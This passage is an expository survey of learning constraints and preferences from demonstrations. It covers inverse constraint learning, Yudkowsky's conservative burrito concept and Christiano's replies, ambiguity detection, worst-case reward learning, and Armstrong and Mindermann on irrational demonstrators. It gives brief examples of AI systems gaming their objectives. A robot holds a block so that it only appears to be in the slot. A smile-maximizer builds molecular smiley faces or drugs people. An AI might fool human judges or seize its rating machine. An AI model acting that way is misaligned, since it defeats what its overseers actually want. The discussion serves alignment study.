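Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random samples each time. Lowering the threshold raised the share of chosen constraints that were false, while adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could match the observed routes closely while choosing many false constraints, so a good fit is poor evidence that the constraints are real.

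In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor to a fixed goal. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide and let the algorithm forbid only squares. It correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, because forbidding those was enough to make the others unlikely to be on anyone's path. It also forbade three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have marked the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of forbidding more free squares.

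The learner had an unusual advantage in this test. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same room before the obstacle was there, so the learner could compare behaviour with and without the constraint. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no recordings of how people acted there before the kitchen's rules applied.

### Neural networks and new bodies

The greedy search examines candidate constraints one at a time, which is impossible when a robot's position and speed can take any value. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates how permissible each state and action is. Training alternates between two steps. An agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraints. Then the network raises its estimate for what the expert did and lowers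 it for what the agent did.

The two adjustments cancel where the agent and the expert behave alike. If the agent takes a shortcut that the expert avoided, the shortcut becomes forbidden. An action that neither takes receives no direct adjustment, so whether it is forbidden depends on how the network generalises. Anwar and colleagues add a small penalty on prohibitions to favour the fewest that explain the expert's behaviour.

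The experiments used two simulated robots, one of them a four-legged "ant", that could move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden rule kept the robots from moving back past a certain point. The method and a rival adapted from imitation learning both matched the expert's reward.

The two methods' results differed once Anwar and colleagues applied the ant's constraints to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot that had to move in a circle. With the constraints from their method, both new agents reached expert level. With those from the rival method, the agents broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules. The rival method's constraints forbade too much, which had done no harm while the ant only had to repeat the expert's task.

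The learned constraints are unreliable, though. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on five robot tasks and a highway simulation based on real traffic recordings. Trained agents provided the demonstrations, because nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe. Agents using the neural maximum entropy method broke the hidden constraint in 0% to 88% of test runs, depending on the task.

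Liu and colleagues also tried keeping a probability distribution over possible constraints and making the agent satisfy constraints sampled from it. This is more cautious than relying on a single estimate. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 59%, and on the highway, agents trained this way still broke the rule about keeping a safe distance in 31% of runs. No method was best on every task.

### One set of rules, many tasks

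Demonstrations with varied goals make a learner less likely to forbid everything it hasn't seen. Someone making toast has no reason to open the dishwasher, but someone cleaning up does, and neither should break a plate. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for one constraint that explains the demonstrations of several tasks with different known rewards. Their method treats learning as a game in which one player trains a policy for each task and the other picks the constraint that those policies break most, compared with the experts.

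One test used a maze where a simulated ant could pass through walls but was penalized for doing so. The learner didn't know where the walls were. It inferred false walls from demonstrations of one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network on each task and combining the ten results also failed. A single network trained on all the tasks together recovered most of the real walls.

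Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the demonstrations would determine the constraint completely, apart from its scale. The learner needs as many sufficiently different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and every expert must get less reward than it could without the constraint. With 20 states and 5 actions, that means 100 policies. They consider this too demanding, and unnecessary if future tasks resemble past ones. With enough sampled tasks, they can guarantee that the learner will be about as safe as the experts on average, even if it never identifies every rule.

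Engineers can also use the learned constraint to supervise other controllers. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to build safety filters, which override controller actions that would lead towards danger.

### Accidents and broken rules

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome. On a slippery floor, someone may try to avoid a square and slide into it anyway, and one such accident would rule out the constraint against entering it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) instead uses the causal version of maximum entropy and *chance constraints*, which ban any action whose probability of leading to a dangerous square exceeds some limit. The learner sets the limit as low as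 it can without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

In a simulated grid where one move in ten slipped in a random direction, the first five constraints the algorithm inferred were correct. The sixth, which was false, lay on the edge of the area that the 100 demonstrations covered. The true constraints it had not yet found were outside that area. The researchers had fixed the risk limit at 25% for every square, so this test didn't show whether the method can learn a person's tolerance for risk.

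Deliberate or careless violations are harder to handle. If the driver goes left once in ten drives, the original rule gives closure a probability of zero, regardless of the other nine. The learner can instead consider a driver who usually obeys the closure but ignores it on one trip in ten. Nine right turns and one left are about 40 times as likely under that hypothesis as under a free choice between equal routes. Allowing for lapses therefore preserves most of the evidence, but the learner has to assume how often they happen.

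In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) learn soft constraints, which penalize an action but don't make it impossible. Kim and colleagues let the learner break a constraint as much as the expert does on average. With noise added to the expert's actions, their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

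Liu and colleagues tested methods on sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. The learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. The neural maximum entropy method was the most robust, but even its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

### When the reward is unknown too

Everything so far depends on the learner knowing the demonstrator's reward. Otherwise, ten right turns may mean only that the driver dislikes the left road, not that the road is forbidden. Observing other drivers can help separate these explanations. If people with very different destinations all avoid a road that would suit many of them, a shared rule becomes more plausible than a shared dislike.

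*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies this idea to recordings from a mixture of people. Its method repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, estimates a reward for each group, and infers the constraints that all groups obey. A dislike shared by everyone would still look like a constraint.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that it can be unsafe to treat the rules as part of the reward and use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a driver may use the fast bus lane on at most half of her trips. Her best policy is to choose it at random half the time. No reward can express this rule, because any reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the two lanes equally, which makes using the bus lane on every trip optimal too.

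Their own method requires safe demonstrators, but they don't have to be optimal and their rewards can be unknown. It assumes that each rule limits a weighted total of known features. If one safe driver spends 10% of her time close to the car in front and another spends 20%, a policy that alternates between their styles is also safe. The learner permits all such mixtures of the demonstrated behavior and forbids everything else.

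This is close to forbidding everything unseen, but here the caution is deliberate. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some possible rules fit the demonstrations and forbid that policy. If the demonstrators pursue enough different goals optimally, the permitted set eventually includes the best safe policy for every goal of the same kind. Until then, it may leave out better policies that are also safe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly at a new task. Their own learner can go beyond such mixtures, but only because they give it the rewards and a limited class of possible constraints.

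### Imagined violations

Many neural methods still need some unsafe behaviour, either from an agent that breaks rules as it explores or from a separate set of recordings that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the violations in a learned model of the environment, so that no robot has to commit them.

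One method takes a short stretch of an expert demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and predicts what would have happened. It then compares the altered version's predicted reward with the expert's, including an estimate of the reward that could be earned afterwards. If the altered version does better, the method treats it as forbidden.

The justification is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one and all the predictions are exact. If an altered stretch earned more without breaking a rule, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more than the best permitted trajectory. That is impossible, so at least one step of the altered stretch must break a rule.

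The proof doesn't show which step in the stretch is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues raise the average estimate of danger over the whole stretch, so the estimate can rise for harmless steps too. They report that in practice a large share of the steps in such stretches were forbidden.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that also received possibly unsafe recordings. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true obstacles, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for the earlier one. For this calculation, they counted the most suspicious 15% of positions on each method's map as obstacles. The score therefore measures how well a method locates the obstacles, but not whether it would forbid too much.

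Routes planned with the earlier method's learned maps spent an average of about 18% of their time inside real obstacles, compared with 7.5% for the new method's. Even a planner with the true map spent about 3% there, because it cut corners. On five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%, though the robots also collected less reward on three of them.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the expert is optimal. If an expert overlooks a legal shortcut that earns more reward, the learner will find it and wrongly infer that it is forbidden. A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. They gave a related learner one demonstration and specified that the constraint was a boundary at an unknown position. For one robot, the learner placed the boundary at −2.98, when the true position was −3. For the ant, whose demonstration fitted the conditions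 for optimality less well, it placed the boundary at −2.05, and so forbade a strip almost one unit wide that the ant was free to use.

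## Drawing a concept narrowly, as in the burrito proposal

A learner that forbids too much loses reward, but a designer may accept that loss when a single mistake could be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a learner that errs toward drawing concepts too narrowly, for use in future AI systems that carry out limited tasks for their users. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the idea with burritos.

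The user shows the AI five burritos and five things that aren't burritos, then asks for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The AI should learn a rule that is fairly simple but lets as few things as possible count as burritos. It should then make something near the middle of what the rule permits.

The simplest rule is inadequate because it contains only the conditions needed to separate the ten examples. If none of the five rejects contained botulinum toxin, the rule doesn't exclude it. The user could add a poisoned burrito to the rejects, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hopes that burritos that happen not to be poisonous can replace these missing negative examples.

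If a concept is defined as a list of the five burritos, each described down to the last molecule, it excludes every other burrito. A learner following the subset principle would choose this definition if it were among the options the learner could consider, and so would a learner that forbids everything it hasn't seen.

### A score for simplicity and coverage

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple score captures the trade-off:

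score = complexity + λ × coverage.

Among the rules that classify the examples correctly, the learner picks the one with the lowest score. A larger λ favours narrower rules.

Suppose the AI describes each item by its width and saltiness, each on a scale from 1 to 10, which gives 100 possible kinds. The five burritos have (width, saltiness) values of (4, 4), (5, 3), (5, 5), (6, 4) and (7, 4). The other five items are as salty as the burritos but have widths from 1 to 3. We can measure a rule's complexity by how many numbers it contains, and its coverage by how many kinds of item it permits.

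| Rule | Complexity | Coverage | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width at least 4 | 1 | 70 | 1.70 | 22.0 | 141 |
| Width 4 to 7, saltiness 3 to 5 | 4 | 12 | 4.12 | 7.6 | 28 |
| Only the five examples | 10 | 5 | 10.05 | 11.5 | 20 |

The simplest rule is best when λ is 0.01, and it permits burritos of any saltiness. The bare list is best when λ is 2. The box in the middle row is best for any λ between 1/8 and 6/7, even if the learner also considers boxes with only two or three limits. A new burrito at (5, 4) would be well inside this box.

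Suppose that the AI also measures bleach, in ten levels, and that none of the ten items contains any. Without a limit on bleach, the box permits 120 kinds. Adding the limit raises the complexity by 1 and cuts the coverage back to 12, so with λ = 0.3 the score falls from 40 to 8.6. The learner therefore excludes bleach even though nobody showed it a burrito containing bleach. But this only works for features that the AI measures.

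The score also depends on how the learner measures complexity. Arbital gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The rule "odd numbers" is simple, "primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and Yudkowsky rejects the bare list as too complex. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* asked whether the list is more complex than the primes rule. The list contains four numbers, while the primes rule contains two numbers and the definition of a prime. The answer depends on which concepts the learner already has.

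This preference for small sets is meant to avoid the worse kind of error, so a conservative learner may act on a narrow rule even when it considers a broader one more probable. Unlike the size principle, the preference doesn't assume that the examples are random draws from the true rule.

### Is this only a penalty on false positives?

Commenters on Arbital asked whether the proposal amounts to a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, meaning things it wrongly accepts as burritos. One of them wrote it as a loss to minimise, where w is the weight on simplicity:

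100(1 − w) × false positive rate + (1 − w) × false negative rate + w × complexity.

The reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how. If the training data is ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, the AI can't work out what the user meant by looking for the simplest rule, and has to stay very close to the positive examples.

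The burrito table supports this reply if the learner measures false positives on its training data. All three rules classify the ten examples perfectly, so the loss still selects "width at least 4" even with a penalty 100 times as large. To penalise an oversalted burrito, the learner needs either a label for one or the assumption that unfamiliar things are probably not burritos, which the coverage term supplies.

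### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2016), another AI safety researcher, suggested that the AI should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose the learner gives the three rules in the table probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An item at (9, 10) then has a 60% chance of being a burrito, and the new one at (5, 4) has a 90% chance. Only a copy of an example would have a higher chance. The learner makes a conservative choice without any coverage term, because whatever satisfies a narrow rule also satisfies the broader ones around it.

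Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that the two approaches are equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. The AI might maximise the probability by removing all staleness, then continue in the same direction past anything a person would call fresh. In logistic regression, for instance, the probability keeps rising with distance from the boundary, so the maximum is infinitely far away. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this, but Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that the AI would consider it. He also worried that an AI modelling human judgement might produce a strange object whose appearance makes people certain it is a burrito.

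Christiano had already conceded that his method needs a good distribution over meanings, and added that Yudkowsky's does too. This seems right, because neither method can choose a narrow hypothesis if the learner doesn't have one.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that a capable learner needs no special rule for conservatism. He felt hopeless about the case where the designers simply hope that the AI will extend the concept to new items as they intended. In the other case he considered, a burrito is whatever some evaluation process would accept, given enough time, and the AI earns reward from that process. An AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it, because making definite burritos earns high reward.

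Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from a few burritos seems much easier than defining an ideal standard, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI couldn't seize and that would catch even poisons its builders didn't know about.

Christiano thought the main question was how powerful this judge must be. If it evaluates only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources per burrito as the AI that makes them, and judging still uses only half as many resources in total as production. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the producer would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

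Such a judge would supply the negative evidence that Yudkowsky's proposal is designed to work without. If the judge is reliable and tests enough unusual burritos, the coverage term adds little. Without a judge, an AI may be able to represent the narrow concept and still have no reason to use it, because the broad concept also fits the labels.

The two also disagreed about how much to build by hand. Christiano wanted to treat most safety problems as learning problems first, and to solve by hand only those that proved difficult. He pointed out that hand-coded solutions have a poor record, and that a conservative AI would be at a disadvantage against one without such limits. Yudkowsky feared that nobody would discover which of them was right until it mattered, since a small system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its tests resembled its training.

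### Searching for extreme cases

Yudkowsky's worry about extremes applies to his own proposal too. In an old thought experiment, designers train an AI on smiling faces and ask for more of them. The simplest concept also covers microscopic smiley faces made of molecules, and an AI maximizing smiles will make those because far more of them fit into the available matter. A conservative concept might require the smile to be on a human head and the person to be feeling pleasure. The AI might then give people heroin, which Yudkowsky considers closer to the intended goal but still no solution.

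He therefore also proposes conservative planning, in which the AI prefers familiar methods. It would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito with nanomachines. If an unfamiliar step seemed better in some important way, the AI could flag it for the user to check.

The concept also has to describe burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. A comment on Arbital relays a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that learned to recognise, from its cameras, when a block was in a slot. The robot then held the block where it only appeared to be in the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

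Even so, a powerful search might find a dangerous item inside a narrow concept. Yudkowsky suggests treating an item as exceptional if it is the only one in the concept with some special property the search was looking for. But then every planned item might count as exceptional because the AI planned it.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

A conservative learner treats doubtful cases as forbidden, but it could ask about them instead. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the task of recognising such cases *inductive ambiguity identification*. It retells a parable about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better learner would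 notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for clarification. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* compares this to a person who asks which category someone meant, or makes new pictures to distinguish the possibilities.

The strongest guarantee that Taylor and colleagues discuss comes from "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. If the labels contain no errors and the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the learner never answers wrongly, because every answer must match the true hypothesis. Each label also eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner with N candidates needs at most N − 1 labels.

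In the burrito example, 72 boxes fit the ten labels. The lower limit on width must be 4, and there are 4 options for the upper limit on width, 3 for the lower limit on saltiness and 6 for the upper limit on saltiness. The learner would accept a burrito at (5, 4) without asking, since all 72 boxes contain it, but would ask about one at (9, 10). It would need at most 71 questions. If every list of items that fits the labels were also a candidate, the learner would have to ask about each new kind of item, so it still needs a bias against such lists.

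The guarantee fails if the user's true rule isn't among the candidates. Suppose the user would reject a burrito at (7, 5) because it is both too wide and too salty. No box can fit the five examples and exclude that corner, so the learner would accept that burrito without asking. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2011 version that handles some failures of this kind, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. If the number doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million labels. Efficient versions of the original method exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few features.

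Other methods need weaker assumptions but give weaker guarantees. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. That condition fails if the Soviets begin to disguise their tanks in response to the classifier. A 95% success rate is also too low where one error could be disastrous. A Bayesian classifier can detect the ambiguity in the tank photographs if it has a variable for whether brightness matters, but choosing the right variables is difficult in practice.

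### Choosing for the worst case

If nobody is available to answer questions, the learner has to act while several rewards still fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the choice whose worst possible loss is smallest. Let F be the feasible set, which can shrink with each new demonstration or comparison, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The robust choice x* minimises

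max L(r, x) over all rewards r in F.

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of x* the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. This loss is zero if some choice is perfect under every reward that fits the feedback.

Skalse and colleagues asked whether all the feasible rewards lead to the same decision. The newer measure also shows how much a disagreement matters. Suppose only two rewards fit. The first gives action A a reward of 1 and action B nothing, while the second gives A 0.9 and B 1. The rewards favour different actions, but always choosing A loses nothing under the first and only 0.1 under the second.

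| Choice | Average loss under the first reward | Average loss under the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A ten times in eleven, otherwise B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Lazzati and Metelli recommend the equal mixture for this type of example, but by their own criterion it is five times worse than always choosing A. The equal mixture would be best only if A earned nothing under the second reward.

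Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a narrower problem than recovering the full reward. It estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest value m and the largest value M of this difference across all feasible rewards, and reports the midpoint, (m + M)/2. The error is then at most (M − m)/2, and any other estimate could be off by more. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide whom to treat when the data don't settle the effects. In one setting, it recommends treatment if the midpoint of the possible range exceeds a threshold.

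In the researchers' simulation, a person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values. From one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories, it has to estimate how much more Alice likes always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Under the feasible rewards, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimates 0.20, with a worst possible error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers.

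The simulation gave Rob-ReL the exact policies and transitions. When it has to estimate them, enough data ensure with high probability that its loss exceeds the uninformativeness by at most any chosen amount. The data needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin. Reducing the uninformativeness itself requires new feedback that rules out more of the feasible rewards, such as a comparison between two new routes, rather than more recordings of the same behaviour.

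### When caution becomes useless

Worst-case choice ignores how plausible each reward is. The household robot has seen its owner walk one extra step to avoid the rug, so the penalty for crossing could be anything from 1 step to, say, 1,000. In a new kitchen, avoiding the rug takes 30 extra steps. Crossing could be up to 970 steps worse than the detour, and the detour up to 29 steps worse than crossing, so the robust robot takes the detour about 97% of the time. If the largest possible penalty is a million steps, it takes the detour 99.997% of the time. The robot's caution therefore depends on an upper limit that the demonstrations don't determine.

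Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, acknowledge that worst-case methods can be too conservative. If an expert's behaviour is optimal for some reward, it is also optimal for any positive multiple of that reward, so the set of feasible rewards has no upper limit. Unless the designer imposes a limit, every policy's worst-case loss can become infinite, which makes it impossible to rank policies by that loss. The robust policy can also be hard to compute.

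They propose minimising the average loss over the feasible rewards instead, which amounts to planning with the average reward. If the robot assigns 99% probability to a penalty of 2 and 1% to a penalty of 1,000, the average penalty is about 12, and the robot should cross. Averaging requires a prior, and one that looks neutral may not be. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any data, and they design priors that avoid this bias. The same choice between averaging and worst-case caution arises in inverse reward design, which treats a designer's stated reward as evidence.

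In the new kitchen, the robot would need neither method if it asked its owner whether she would rather have it cross the rug or walk 30 extra steps. Either answer would reduce the worst-case loss from about 28 steps to zero, although the robot still wouldn't know the exact penalty.

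## Demonstrators who make systematic mistakes

The methods described so far assume that a person either acts well or makes random mistakes. But people also repeat the same mistakes. They underestimate how long work will take and give in to small, immediate pleasures. A learner that treats this behaviour as intended will infer that people want the results of their mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could infer both what a person wants and what mistakes they make from behaviour alone. They define a *planner* as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, biases and habits. The learner knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

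Take someone who always picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Suppose that vanilla has a reward of 0.

| Explanation | Reward for chocolate | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of chocolate | 1 | Pick the flavour with the highest reward |
| Perverse hater of chocolate | −1 | Pick the flavour with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit who wants nothing | 0 | Pick chocolate, whatever the rewards |

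All three explanations predict chocolate every time. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.

A rational driver's reward was ambiguous too, but watching her in several environments narrowed it down. More environments may not help when the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

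### How much a wrong guess can cost

Suppose that a robot has to choose on this person's behalf. Its *regret* is the value it loses by following its own policy π instead of the best policy for the true reward:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here V(π, R) is the value of π under the reward R, and V*(R) is the highest value any policy can reach. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy π:

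max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all R and π′.

Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose. The robot can't rule that function out, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

The best policy for a reward −R is the worst one for R. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst values under R, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving the wrong ice cream can reduce the reward by up to 2. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no other rule does better.

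### Why a preference for simple explanations fails

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses does not work here, although it is the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit, as with the short encodings that help a language learner. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also determines it, because running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A short addition therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
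2. Three *degenerate* pairs can be built directly from the policy. The habit pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy pair makes those rewards negative and takes the action with the lowest.
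3. A program for any of these pairs needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions. All three are therefore almost as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Now take any fitting pair (p, R), including the true one. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then does what p would do. The two sign changes cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Flipping the signs takes a few instructions, and flipping them again restores the original, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other.

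The data can't correct the learner's preference, because every fitting pair predicts the same behaviour. The size principle doesn't help for the same reason.

Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, the habit pair adds 100 bits, and the pair a thoughtful observer would accept adds 1,000. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the habit pair is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other pair, so the learner would conclude that the person wants nothing.

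### What is proved and what is conjectured

Any reward fits any behaviour, and a pair and its negation fit equally well, but the claims about complexity depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages they call reasonable, in which the conversions described above add at most a small number of bits, c. They point out that someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. The conversions look short in ordinary languages, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. However, there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

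Even a small c can matter, since under the same prior a difference of 20 bits makes one pair a million times as probable as another. The proof limits the difference in length between a pair and its negation but does not determine which is shorter. A learner might strongly favour one of them, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to be the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't state this formally, because a formal definition of a sensible pair would probably solve the whole problem. Their first argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a planner would have to include the size of every such effect.

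This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, which already contains all these effects. The conjecture depends more on the argument that separating mistakes from wants requires judgements that behaviour doesn't settle. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A sensible pair would therefore include information about the person judging as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method for separating mistakes from wants, though they don't treat this as proof.

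The conjecture could be false if people do act by planning towards goals. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might then contain their goals and their way of planning, and the sensible pair would be only slightly longer than the policy. But the degenerate pairs and the sensible pair's negation would still be about as short, so simplicity alone would not reliably identify the right pair.

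### Other kinds of simplicity, and looking inside

Perhaps the problem comes from measuring only program length. A measure that also counted running time would penalise the greedy pair, which is slow because its planner has to work out what the person would do again for each available action. But the habit pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself, so this measure would not rule it out.

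Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't work either, because the habit pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Another suggestion, to require that the two parts be about equally complex, excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the habit pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can divide the complexity in any proportion.

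A learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with her belief about who will win. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

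### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't establish these beliefs, a limit they compare to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

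One candidate is to trust what people say about how they want to live more than what they do. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online post about learning everything humans care about, proposes that an AI should first learn how people want to live while they work out their values. The post's author replies that this assumes people might be mistaken in anything they do, but not in how they say they want their lives to go. He thinks this assumption is better than most of its kind but could still be wrong. For instance, people might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. The commenter agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go.

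### Modelling known mistakes

Psychologists have described many biases precisely enough to be written as planners. One is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. A simple version divides an amount by 1 + 0.2 × the delay in days. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $92. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these feel like $15.28 and $14.29. With a constant discount factor, they would make the same choice however far off the two rewards were.

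In 2016 Owain Evans and colleagues studied how to infer rewards from people whose discounting of the future is roughly hyperbolic. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the approach as Bayesian inference over a person's preferences and specific biases at the same time. Evans and colleagues also showed how repeated mistakes can mislead a learner that expects only random ones.

Suppose that a woman values a large reward 2 units more than a smaller one. She sets out for the large reward ten times, but passes the smaller one on the way and gives in to it every time. Under a maximum entropy model, her choices are about 485 million times as likely if she values the smaller reward 2 units more as they are under her true preference (a factor of e² for each trip). More trips strengthen the error. A learner whose hypotheses include hyperbolic discounting can fit her behaviour without reversing her preferences.

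Assuming the wrong bias is also dangerous. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

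A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner finds out nothing about them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

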